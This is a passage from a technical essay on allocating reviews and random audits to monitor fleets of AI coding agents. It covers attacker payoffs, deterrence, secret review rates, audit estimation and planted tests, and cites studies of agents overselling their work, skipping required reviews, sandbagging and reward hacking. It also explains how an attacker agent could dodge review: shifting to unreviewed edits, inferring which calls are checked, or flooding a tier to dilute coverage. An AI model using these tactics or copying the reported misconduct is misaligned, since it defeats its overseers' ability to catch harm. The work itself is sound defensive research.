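[20,000 × (1 − *V*/20) + 9,000 × (1 − *V*/40) + 1,000 × (1 − *V*/50)] / 0.8 = 10,000,

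which gives *V* = 17.7. Reads stay unreviewed because even a read that is certain to escape yields only 5.

The first 250 reviews lower the attacker's best payoff by 10 units, and the last 3,625 lower it by only 2.3. Protecting edits takes many reviews because there are 20,000 edits, and most of the ones reviewed are harmless.

### The cost in accidents

Equalised rates take reviews away from the actions where accidents do the most damage. They prevent 476 units of accidental loss a day, compared with 616 under the ranked plan. A compromise is to review all irreversible or external actions, 72% of shell commands and web requests, and 12.5% of edits. This does nearly as well as equalised rates against the attacker and much better against accidents.

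| Plan | Attacker's best payoff | Accidental loss prevented per day |
|---|---|---|
| Review 10% of everything | 46 | 64 |
| Ranked plan | 20 | 616 |
| Equalised rates | 17.7 | 476 |
| Compromise | 18 | 558 |

Accepting a payoff of 18 instead of 17.7 therefore prevents another 82 units of accidental loss a day. The equalised plan gives the best protection against the worst attack, but few defenders should follow it exactly.

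Even the compromise is hard to justify if attacks are rare. It gives up 58 units a day to reduce the damage from each attack by 2 units, so it is worthwhile only if there are at least 29 attacks a day. Fewer attacks would justify it if an attacker could do far more damage than an accident. If every reachable harm were 100 times larger, the compromise would save 200 units per attack, and one attack every three or four days would be enough.

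The monitor also needs recall (*r*) above 60% for reviewing edits to be worthwhile in this fleet. Reviewing every irreversible or external action still leaves the attacker (1 − *r*) × 50. With 80% recall this is 10, but with 50% recall it is 25, which is more than an unreviewed edit yields. The attacker would then prefer the fully reviewed tier, so reviewing edits would achieve nothing. The threshold applies to recall against an attacker, which is probably lower than recall on accidents because an attacker can choose the kind of harm the monitor detects least well.

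### Whether people switch

These calculations assume that an attacker moves to another tier as soon as they would gain more there. Studies of tax enforcement and policing have measured the extent of this kind of shift, which criminologists call displacement.

Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017), in *Dodging the Taxman*, studied almost 8,000 notices that Ecuador's tax authority sent to firms in 2011 and 2012. The authority told each firm that it had reported less revenue than appeared in other records, such as its customers' tax filings, and asked for a corrected return. Only 10–20% of the firms filed one. When the notice included the authority's revenue figure, 36% of the firms that responded reported exactly that amount. But for every extra dollar of revenue, the firms reported 96 cents of extra costs, so they paid little more tax. They most often listed these costs under "Other Administrative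 Costs", which is hard to verify.

The tax years in question had already ended, so the firms had changed only what they reported, not how they did business. Some of the added costs may have been real, because Carrillo and colleagues also found signs that firms had left out genuine costs to look smaller. But honest correction probably doesn't explain most of the pattern, since the offset was about the same for small and large discrepancies.

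Customs enforcement in the Philippines had a similar result. *Can Enforcement Backfire?* (Yang 2008) examined a reform that targeted one method of avoiding import duties, but only for shipments from some countries, and used shipments from other countries as a comparison. Importers used the targeted method less and another method more, and the data are consistent with no change in total avoidance. The shift was larger for products with higher tariffs and import volumes. The paper attributes this to a fixed cost of switching, which is worth paying only when enough money is at stake.

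The best experiment on policing found that it displaced some crime. For *Place-based interventions at scale* (2019), Blattman, Green and colleagues worked with the city of Bogotá in 2016 to randomly assign 1,919 high-crime streets to doubled police patrols for eight months, better city services, both or neither. Crime, especially property crime, seemed to move to nearby streets, though earlier research had suggested that those streets would benefit too. Blattman and colleagues could rule out a fall in total crime of more than 2–3%, but they found suggestive evidence that homicides and rapes fell by 5% across the city.

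In the version published in 2021, Blattman and colleagues suggest that people with a lasting motive go elsewhere, while crimes of passion don't happen if a police officer is nearby. This distinction resembles the one between opponents and accidents. If a monitor stops an overeager agent from deleting a database, the agent has no reason to look for an unreviewed way to do damage, unless the deletion was a step towards finishing its task.

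The case for equalised rates is weaker if only some attackers would switch actions. Suppose half would move to edits under the ranked plan and the rest would keep using irreversible or external actions. The average payoff across all attackers would be 15, lower than the 17.7 that each can get under equalised rates. The ranked plan does better on average unless more than 77% of attackers switch.

An AI agent may be able to switch tools very easily. A tax evader has to find a new method and a thief a new street, but a coding agent usually has both the edit tool and the shell available in the same session. Instructions planted by an outsider can be less flexible, because the outsider has to choose in advance which tool to name. Full displacement is therefore a safer assumption for a capable agent than for a planted web page, though we can't tell from the evidence on people how often either would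 switch.

### Reducing the reachable harm

Reviews lower the attacker's payoff. The defender can also lower it by reducing the damage an action could do if it got through, for example by limiting which files an agent can edit or by testing each release before it reaches users.

Suppose such measures halve the harm an attacker can do through edits, from 20 to 10. Under the ranked plan, the attacker's payoffs are 5 for reads, 10 for edits, 8 for shell commands and web requests, and 10 for irreversible or external actions. The attacker's best result falls from 20 to 10. Reallocating reviews could not lower it further, because the plan already reviews every irreversible or external action. The ranked plan also prevents the most accidental loss, so the defender no longer has to choose between limiting attacks and preventing accidents.

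Reaching a payoff of 10 through reviews alone would take about 21,900 reviews a day, more than twice the budget. The defender would have to review 62.5% of edits, 94% of shell commands and web requests, and all irreversible or external actions.

A defender should therefore look first for ways to contain tiers that are too large to review and that an attacker could use to do serious damage. In this fleet that means edits. Containing reads wouldn't help, since they are never the attacker's best option. Containing shell commands and web requests would help somewhat by freeing reviews for other tiers, but the attacker could still use edits.

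### Making an attack not worth trying

So far the attacker has lost nothing by trying and failing. If being caught costs the attacker *C*, the payoff becomes

(1 − *r* *x*) × *H* − *r* *x* × *C*.

The attacker's expected payoff is zero when *r* *x* = *H* / (*H* + *C*), and with any more coverage the attacker does better by not attacking. If *C* is 100, edits need coverage of 20/120 divided by 0.8, or about 21%.

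| Kind of action | Coverage needed to deter an attack | Reviews per day |
|---|---|---|
| Reads and searches | 6% | 4,167 |
| Edits inside the project | 21% | 4,167 |
| Shell commands and web requests | 36% | 3,214 |
| Irreversible or external actions | 42% | 417 |
| All | | 11,964 |

Deterring attacks in every tier would take nearly 2,000 more reviews than the fleet has capacity for. The defender can do almost as well by leaving reads unreviewed. An attacker can then gain 5 from a read at no risk, so the defender only has to make every other action worth less than 5 to the attacker. This requires reviewing about 16% of edits, 31% of shell commands and web requests, and 37.5% of irreversible or external actions, or about 6,300 reviews in total.

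The defender can use the other 3,700 reviews to prevent accidents. If they cover the rest of the irreversible or external actions and then more shell commands and web requests, the whole plan prevents 543 units of accidental loss a day. An attacker who fears the penalty chooses a read and does 5 units of damage. The main benefit of committing to the rates in advance is that the defender can steer the attacker towards the least harmful option.

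Penalties can also harm the defender. In the model by Blocki and colleagues, a harsh policy does so whether or not anyone breaks the rules. In their example, employees who fear heavy fines are less productive. With agents, the harm comes mainly from false alarms. If the defender revoked an agent's credentials after every flag, each false alarm would stop harmless work. Imposing the penalty only after an investigation confirms the flag would do less harm.

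### What an AI agent loses by being caught

An outsider who plants instructions on a web page may lose almost nothing when one agent's monitor blocks them, because other agents can still read the page. The outsider loses more if the defender responds by blocking the page for every agent or finding out who wrote it.

How much a misaligned agent loses by being caught depends on its goal. If it can achieve the goal in a single session, and the session is ended after a failed attempt, it loses only the chance to try again. If the goal requires many sessions, it could lose much more, because the developer might retrain the model or withdraw it from use. But an agent with that much to lose might wait for a better opportunity, so a lack of attacks wouldn't show that it was safe.

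Deterrence also requires the agent to know roughly how likely it is to be caught. An agent that overestimates its ability to avoid detection will attack anyway. An agent that is confused about its instructions, or does damage by mistake, isn't weighing penalties.

Any value of *C* for an AI agent is therefore a guess, and relying on one can leave the defender worse off. If the defender uses the rates in the deterrence table but being caught is no penalty to the agent, the agent can expect 33 from an irreversible or external action, nearly twice its best payoff under equalised rates. The plan that steers attackers towards reads is less sensitive to a wrong guess. It covers all irreversible or external actions, and the attacker's best payoff is about 19 if the penalty has no effect.

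### When the budget is too small to deter anyone

In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study auditing when many people who file claims, such as applicants for benefits or loans, can cheat at once. Each person has a true type and may claim a higher one to get a larger payment. The auditor announces a policy, checks some claims and fines those it catches lying. Das and colleagues assume that the claimants then settle into whichever stable pattern of behaviour is worst for the auditor.

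With a fixed audit budget, each top claim is less likely to be audited as more people claim the top type. Let β be the extra payment for claiming the top type instead of the one below, divided by the fine for a false top claim. If the number of audits is no more than β times the number of claimants, everyone claiming the top type is a stable outcome under any audit policy within the budget. The auditor then does best by using every audit on top claims and collecting the fines.

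For example, suppose the two highest payments are 2 and 3 and the fine for a false top claim is 4.5. Then β = 1/4.5, or 22%. With 1,000 claimants and 200 audits, if everyone claims the top type, each faces a 20% chance of an audit. A liar expects 3 − 0.2 × 4.5 = 2.1, which is more than the 2 that someone of the second-highest type gets by telling the truth. With 250 audits, a liar expects 1.9, so people of that type would rather be honest.

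Above the threshold, the auditor can threaten to move the whole budget to claims of the top type if more people than expected make them. The budget is large enough that universal lying can't last, so in the model the auditor never has to carry out the threat. Doubling the fine also halves the audit rate needed to keep people honest in this model.

The model leaves out some difficulties of monitoring AI agents. It assumes that audits never miss a lie and that the fine is always at least as large as the payment, so nobody would lie if an audit were certain. But its assumption that everyone settles on the worst outcome may fit AI agents better than people. A fleet often runs thousands of copies of one AI model, and if one copy is inclined to misbehave in some situation, the others probably are too.

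The fleet's coverage can fall in the same way. The equalised plan allots 6,280 reviews to 9,000 shell commands and web requests. If the number of calls in that tier doubles and the budget doesn't change, coverage falls from 70% to 35%, and the attacker's payoff there rises from 17.7 to about 29. Someone who controls several agents could cause the surge deliberately. The defender should therefore set a minimum coverage rate for each dangerous tier instead of a fixed number of reviews, and slow the agents down when the reviewers can't keep up.

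### Repeated attempts

Partial review works better when a session offers several chances to catch the harm, and this applies to attackers too. Suppose an agent makes ten harmful edits under the equalised plan. At 15% coverage and 80% recall, each has a 12% chance of being caught. If the draws are independent, all ten escape with probability

(1 − 0.8 × 0.15)¹⁰ = 0.88¹⁰ = 28%.

The result depends heavily on how the defender draws the sample. If the defender reviews every edit in 15% of sessions, an attack with all ten edits in one session escapes about 85% of the time. Drawing individual edits instead is much more likely to catch this attack. The whole attack then escapes 36% of the time if the monitor would either recognise all ten edits or miss all ten.

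Repeated attempts can also make one tier more attractive than another, even when review rates make them equally attractive for a single attempt. Suppose the attacker keeps going until the first catch. If each call has a chance *q* of being caught, an average of (1 − *q*)/*q* calls succeed first. Under equalised rates, this is about 7 for edits and less than 1 for shell commands and web requests. If each successful call does the full reachable harm, the attacker would do about 150 units of damage through edits and 32 through shell commands and web requests. In a tier with no reviews, the attacker would never be caught.

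For edits, the defender can recover some of this loss. After a reviewer catches one bad edit, an investigator can check the agent's earlier edits and use version control to reverse the bad ones. This doesn't work for reads if the agent has already passed the private data out of the session. Limiting the number of records an agent can read caps the damage without using any reviews. Without such a limit, the defender should estimate reachable harm from everything an attacker could do through the tier before someone notices, instead of from a single call.

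### Keeping the rates secret

Keeping review rates secret can help if they stay secret. An attacker who doesn't know about the ranked plan might go for the largest reachable harm and get 10, while one who knows about it gets 20 from an edit. Under equalised rates, an attacker gains nothing by knowing the plan, because the three most dangerous tiers all yield 17.7.

A defender can rarely be sure what an attacker knows. Anthropic publishes which kinds of action skip Claude Code's classifier, and an outsider could guess that a busy defender reviews few edits. An agent may also be able to tell which calls a monitor checks before they run, because those calls take longer. Blocki and colleagues argue that an audit system should be secure even if its rules are public, as cryptographers require of their algorithms.

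*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) shows that in many security games, a defender doesn't need to know whether the attacker can observe the defender's coverage rates. The rates that work best against an attacker who observes them are also a best response to one who can't. This holds if a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group. The fleet's reviews meet that condition because each covers a single call. However, the result often fails when the attacker can hit several targets at once, as an agent that makes many calls can.

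Secrecy also conflicts with deterrence. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) points out that the benefit of commitment depends on the attacker seeing what the defender does over time. An attacker who doesn't know that the defender reviews 21% of edits has no reason to be deterred by that rate. A defender who wants to deter attacks could announce a minimum review rate for each tier and keep any reviews above that rate secret.

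The defender should always keep secret which individual calls it will review. Reviewing every seventh edit gives almost the same coverage as reviewing a random 15%, but an attacker who works out the pattern can avoid every review. The defender should make the random draw on a system that the agents can't read or change, and only after the agent has committed to the call.

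## Measuring the harm among unreviewed actions

Under the ranked plan, the fleet's monitor catches about 30 harmful calls a day. Nobody reviews edits, so it would catch the same 30 whether agents made no harmful edits or a thousand. A change in the count is also hard to interpret. If it fell to 15, agents might have become safer, the monitor might have got worse at recognising harm, or an opponent might have switched from calls to edits.

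Reviews miss some harmful calls. If the monitor catches *k* harmful calls with recall *r*, it misses about *k*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which for the fleet is 30 × 0.2/0.8, or 7.5 a day. Other harmful calls are never reviewed, and their number can't be calculated from figures about reviewed calls. The fleet leaves 90,000 calls unreviewed (70,000 reads and 20,000 edits). In the invented table, 17 of these are harmful, but a real defender would have to review some of the 90,000 to find that out.

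### Estimating from a random audit

A random audit is a full review of actions picked by chance from those nothing has flagged. If every unreviewed call has a 5% chance of an audit, each harmful call that turns up represents 20, so three harmful calls suggest a total of 60. Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published the general form in 1952. If call *i* has a chance πᵢ of an audit, then

estimated number of harmful calls = sum of 1/πᵢ over the harmful calls found.

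The estimate is right on average because each harmful call adds 1/πᵢ with probability πᵢ and nothing otherwise. Its average contribution is therefore πᵢ × 1/πᵢ = 1, and these averages add up to the true number of harmful calls. This holds however the harm is distributed, as long as the defender sets the probabilities, records them and gives every call some chance of being reviewed. To estimate loss instead of a count, the defender adds up *L*ᵢ/πᵢ over the harmful calls found in review.

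A single day's estimate can be far off. If an audit of 5% of calls finds three harmful ones, the estimated total is 60, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 14 to about 170. If the audit misses a fifth of the harmful calls it examines, each finding represents 25 harmful calls instead of 20, and the estimate rises to 75.

False alarms distort the estimate much more than misses do. At a 1% false positive rate, 4,500 audits produce about 45 false alarms, and multiplying those by 20 would inflate the estimate by about 900 harmful calls. The defender therefore has to confirm each finding before counting it.

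In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) are more optimistic about using AI models to measure how common misbehaviour is. They had several models read agent sessions that people had labelled. At a 5% false positive rate, the best models caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which a model hides its true abilities. Hall and Thompson conclude that such models are extremely useful for estimating average rates, but not for catching nearly every case.

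An estimate can correct for known error rates:

share harmful = (share flagged − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

This method works well for common behaviour but poorly for rare harm. With 80% recall and a false positive rate *f* of 5%, an error of 0.1 percentage points in *f* changes the estimate for the fleet by 120 harmful calls, about seven times the true number.

The auditor should also differ from the everyday monitor. If that monitor never detects a certain kind of harm, using it to audit more calls won't reveal that harm. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, points out that a process for labelling sessions can use far more time and compute than a monitor in daily use. For example, the process can combine many monitors or use tools to check an agent's claims. A defender who lacks the resources to do this for the whole audit could do it for a random part.

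### When the audit finds nothing

Suppose the defender audits 5% of the 90,000 calls and finds no harm. If *N* of the calls were harmful, the chance of missing them all would be about

(1 − 0.05)ᴺ.

Suppose a random audit of 5% of the unreviewed calls finds no harmful ones. If there were *N* harmful calls, the chance of the audit missing them all is about 0.95^*N*. This drops to 5% when *N* is about 58, so the defender can be 95% confident that there were no more than about 58 harmful calls. The rule of three approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the share audited, which gives 60. If the audit recognizes only 80% of the harmful calls it samples, the limit rises to 3/(0.05 × 0.8) = 75.

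| Share audited | Reviews a day | Harmful calls still possible | The same, allowing for 80% recall | Chance of finding nothing if 17 calls are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 300 | 375 | 87% |
| 5% | 4,500 | 60 | 75 | 50% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 30 | 38 | 24% |

The fleet makes 17 harmful unreviewed calls a day, but even the 5% audit would find none of them on half of all days. It would also use nearly half the review budget. Moving 4,500 reviews away from shell commands and web requests adds about 107 units of loss a day, while moving 900 adds about 21.

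Smaller daily audits become informative as their results accumulate. At 900 a day, the defender audits 27,000 calls in 30 days. If none were found harmful, the defender could put an upper bound of 10 a day on the average number of harmful calls, or 12.5 after allowing for imperfect recall. At the fleet's true rate, the defender would expect to find about four harmful calls in that month. However, a monthly average can hide one very bad day, and audits from before a model update may reveal little about the new version.

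These limits hold only if the defender samples calls individually rather than by whole session, because harmful calls may cluster in a few sessions. The auditor can still read the rest of the session to judge a sampled call.

### Sampling more heavily where harm would be worst

A 1% audit of everything examines 700 reads and only 200 edits, although an opponent could do four times as much damage with an edit. With reachable harm of *H* per call in each tier, an audit that finds nothing limits the total harm at 95% confidence to

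3 × the largest value of *H*/π in any tier.

For the 1% audit, edits give the largest value, so the limit is 3 × 20/0.01 = 6,000 units. If the defender instead uses the same 900 reviews to audit 2.4% of edits and 0.6% of reads, the limit falls to 2,500 units for either tier or any mixture of them. The best audit rates are therefore proportional to reachable harm. The 2,500-unit limit is still over three times the fleet's total daily loss from accidents, because it assumes that every undetected call does the worst possible damage.

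The Horvitz–Thompson weights now differ between tiers. A harmful edit represents about 42 calls and a harmful read about 167, so a single harmful read in the sample can dominate the estimate. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (Li, Bi and Ding, 2026) analyses the same difficulty for an agent whose records come from an earlier system. Situations that are rare in the records but common in the agent's intended work get large weights, which make the estimate imprecise. If the records never include a situation, collecting more of the same kind doesn't help.

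Li and colleagues therefore add a limited number of trials in situations that matter to the agent's work but that the records cover poorly. In two simulated environments and on driving data from Waymo, this gave more accurate estimates than using the existing records alone. The equivalent for the fleet is to audit some calls to every tool, including tools that agents have just started using.

### Selective labels

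A defender who trains a model to choose reviews needs examples of harmful and harmless actions, but usually has labels only for actions that someone reviewed. Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues called this the selective labels problem in a 2017 paper of that name. One of their examples is bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. Judges may also jail people for reasons missing from the record, such as their behaviour in court. Released and jailed defendants with similar records may therefore pose different risks, and a model trained on those released may underestimate the risk of releasing the others.

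Their remedy, contraction, relies on some judges being stricter than others. The researchers start with the defendants released by the most lenient judge. The algorithm picks more of these defendants to jail until its release rate matches a stricter judge's. The researchers then compare how often the remaining defendants and those the stricter judge released fail to appear. The comparison is fair only if the judges receive similar cases, as they do when courts assign cases at random.

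In the fleet, the ranked plan produces no labels for edits. A model trained on its reviews can only extrapolate the risk of edits from other calls, and if the logs record unreviewed calls as harmless, it learns that edits are safe. It then ranks them last, nobody reviews them, and the next training set repeats the error. Contraction relies on comparing stricter and more lenient reviewers, so it can't fix this when one rule selects reviews for the whole fleet. Random audits can fix it by supplying labels for calls the model would have ranked too low for review. In training, each audited call should have a weight of 1/π so that the few hundred audited edits represent all 20,000.

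Tax authorities face a similar choice between finding violations and learning where they are. In a 2023 paper, Peter Henderson and colleagues treated audit selection at the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) as a bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts and each play can earn money and also provides information. The IRS wants audits that recover a lot of money, but it also has to estimate the tax gap, the difference between what people owe and what they pay. Auditing only the most suspicious returns reveals little about the rest.

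Henderson and colleagues grouped tax returns by predicted underpayment and chose returns to audit at random, giving groups with higher predictions a higher chance of selection. They weighted each audited return by the inverse of its selection probability to get an unbiased estimate of the tax gap, and the audits still recovered an amount comparable to standard methods. The result may not transfer fully to the agent fleet, where reviewing a random edit prevents far less loss than reviewing a shell command.

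The fleet's 900 random audits reduce the loss prevented by the ranked plan by about 3%. A defender who can't accept that reduction could use the smaller sample of 200 edits a day described earlier, which reduces prevented loss by less than 5 units. Many bandit methods explore less as they learn, but a defender should keep a minimum audit rate because new models, tools and projects can make old labels misleading. With a minimum rate, an opponent also can't count on any tool to escape review.

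### Planted tests and replayed incidents

Random audits find too few harmful calls to measure recall quickly. Measuring a recall of about 80% to within ten percentage points takes around 60 known harmful calls. The 5% audit examines fewer than one harmful call a day, so collecting 60 would take more than two months. The defender can measure recall sooner by planting harmful actions and counting how many the monitor catches.

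Apollo Research makes such tests by collecting real coding sessions and inserting failures from a library of more than 40 kinds. Some of these failures come from real incidents and others from theoretical concerns such as scheming. Because the testers know what each session contains, they can score the monitor without first having to discover the harm.

Planting more test calls gives a more precise estimate of the monitor's recall. If the monitor catches 8 of 10 planted calls, its true recall on calls like these could be anywhere from 49% to 94%. If it catches 80 of 100, the range is 71% to 87%. Dividing the 100 tests equally among four kinds of action leaves 25 for each, and catching 20 of 25 gives a range of 61% to 91% for that kind.

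A planted test attack should go through every stage of monitoring, including human review. Later filters can discard a session that an earlier stage flagged, so testing the monitor alone overstates the recall of the whole process. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, notes that Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how many of those attacks reach human review.

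Replaying recorded incidents avoids the need to invent harmful actions, but the record contains only incidents that someone noticed. GovAI raises this objection to a result from OpenAI, whose monitor flagged every session that employees had independently flagged. Suppose 100 sessions are harmful and 20 of them are obvious. If the employees and the monitor each catch exactly those 20, the monitor has flagged every session the employees flagged, but its recall is only 20%.

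Planted harm may also differ from real harm for other reasons. Testers can insert only failures they have thought of, and an inserted action may not fit the rest of the session, which makes it easier to spot. In Hall and Thompson's test, many of the sandbagging sessions came from models instructed to sabotage the task, and someone then edited those instructions out of the models' written reasoning. A model that sabotages a task without being told to might leave different traces.

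Defenders can partly check whether planted actions are realistic by mixing them with real harmful ones and asking a reviewer to tell them apart. If the reviewer can, the recall measured on planted actions may not apply to real harm. If not, the planted actions resemble the harm the defender has already found, but they may still differ from harm that no one has found. GovAI therefore makes realism a condition for trusting any other results from synthetic attacks.

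### A base rate from real coding sessions

In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, one of the few measurements of agent misconduct in ordinary work. It covers about 8,600 sessions, some from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions, and the rest from Transluce's own use of agents. It measured overselling, in which an agent gives the user a materially better picture of its work than the evidence supports, and monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens or skips a check on its work without the user's permission.

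In one case of overselling, an agent asked a user 16 questions through a broken tool that returned only empty answers. The agent invented all 16 answers and saved them as the user's decisions. A typical case of monitor evasion is merging code without a required review.

Transluce had a language model, Claude Opus 5, judge each session against a detailed rubric. The researchers had tested the rubrics on 100 random sessions, compared the results with a small hand-labelled set, and used another model to argue against each severe verdict so they could correct the rubrics. A case counted as severe if the conduct was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into live use.

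| | SWE-chat, all cases | SWE-chat, severe | Transluce's sessions, all cases | Transluce's sessions, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 14.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Overselling | 34.7% | 1.8% | 5.7% | 0.1% |

The study's headline figure of around 2% for each behaviour is therefore the rate in the public sessions. Across both sources, the severe rate for each behaviour is about 1.1%. One user accounted for 41 of the severe monitor-evasion cases in SWE-chat, almost half, possibly because that user's projects had explicit review rules for agents to break. Without those 41 cases, the rate of severe monitor evasion in SWE-chat would be about 1.1% instead of 1.9%.

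Severe cases may be more common than the study found, because Transluce designed the rubrics to avoid false positives and counted a case as severe only if the session alone could prove it. The judge also had trouble with omissions, such as an agent neglecting to start a required review. The study may also have overcounted, because some users may have been happy for the agent to skip a check. Nearly four fifths of the SWE-chat sessions judged for monitor evasion came from Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, so the rates may be out of date.

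A defender can use these figures as a rough starting point for sessions, but not for individual calls. If the fleet ran 7,700 sessions a day, its 54 harmful calls would affect at most 0.7% of them, which falls between the severe rates in the two sources. Overselling would not appear in the fleet's figures, because the misleading claim is usually in a message to the user and not in a tool call. Because the two sources differ so widely, a defender should replace these figures with local audit results as soon as possible.

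### What a monitoring report should state

The people who decide whether a fleet may keep running need to know how much harm could have gone undetected, which they can't learn from a list of caught actions. The table shows an example monthly report for the fleet, in which 900 of the 10,000 daily reviews are random audits of edits and reads at the rates worked out above. The other figures are invented.

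| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Coverage by tool | Irreversible or external actions 100%, shell commands and web requests 90%, edits 2.4%, reads and searches 0.6% |
| Coverage by deployment | Agents on customer projects: all calls open to review. Agents on test machines: none |
| Recall from planted tests | 80 of 100 caught, range 71–87% |
| Time from harmful action to detection | Median 40 minutes, longest 9 hours |
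| Backlog | 120 calls waiting, the oldest for 50 minutes. 35 calls ran because no reviewer was free |
| Harmful edits | 6 found in 30 days. Estimate 10 a day, range 4–23 |
| Harmful reads and searches | 1 found in 30 days. Estimate 7 a day, range 0–39 |

The ranges for edits and reads treat recall as exactly 80%. If recall were only 71%, the upper limit for edits would be 26 a day. If the audits had found nothing, the report would give the upper limit from the rule of three instead of an estimate of zero.

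Coverage should be recorded separately for each deployment because an average can hide a large gap. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise in which an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, estimated how much of OpenAI's internal agent activity its monitors covered. They had access to the company's code and interviewed about a dozen staff. *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI’s Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that 99.2% of internal Codex traffic was eligible for monitoring. For agents that used the company's models through another internal service, the estimate was roughly 75% to 94%, counting only models at least as strong as GPT-5.5.

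Those figures describe the system in July 2026, before OpenAI's later changes. They also measure eligibility, which is an upper limit on what a monitor actually examined. The width of the second range suggests that a large organisation may not know its own coverage precisely, so coverage, like recall, should be reported as a range.

GovAI recommends that companies publish several of the same figures: coverage by type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share that reviewers then escalate, and the delay before detection. Apollo Research's proposal, *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), starts from claims that a developer should be able to defend. These include that its monitors cover every internal deployment, that they would detect a rogue internal deployment (an agent operating inside the company but outside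 its control), and that they are trustworthy.

Coverage figures help assess the claim about deployment, and planted tests help assess the claim about detection. Neither can establish that the monitor is trustworthy, since a monitor that performs well on tests could still behave differently when it reviews a model like itself. This matters in practice because developers often build monitors from their own internal models. A different model or a person could repeat a random sample of the monitor's reviews, which would provide some evidence of its trustworthiness, especially if the monitor can't tell which reviews are in the sample.

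OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which testers deliberately look for failures. A monitoring report can draw on all three. Planted tests measure recall on known kinds of harm, random audits estimate how often harm occurs in real work, and adversarial testers may find kinds of harm that nobody had thought to plant. The number of failures these testers find shouldn't go into the estimate of daily harm, because they search where they expect problems and their chance of finding any given failure is unknown.

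Outsiders can check figures that a company has reasons to keep private. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. A defender could give assessors like these the full report and publish only minimum coverage rates.
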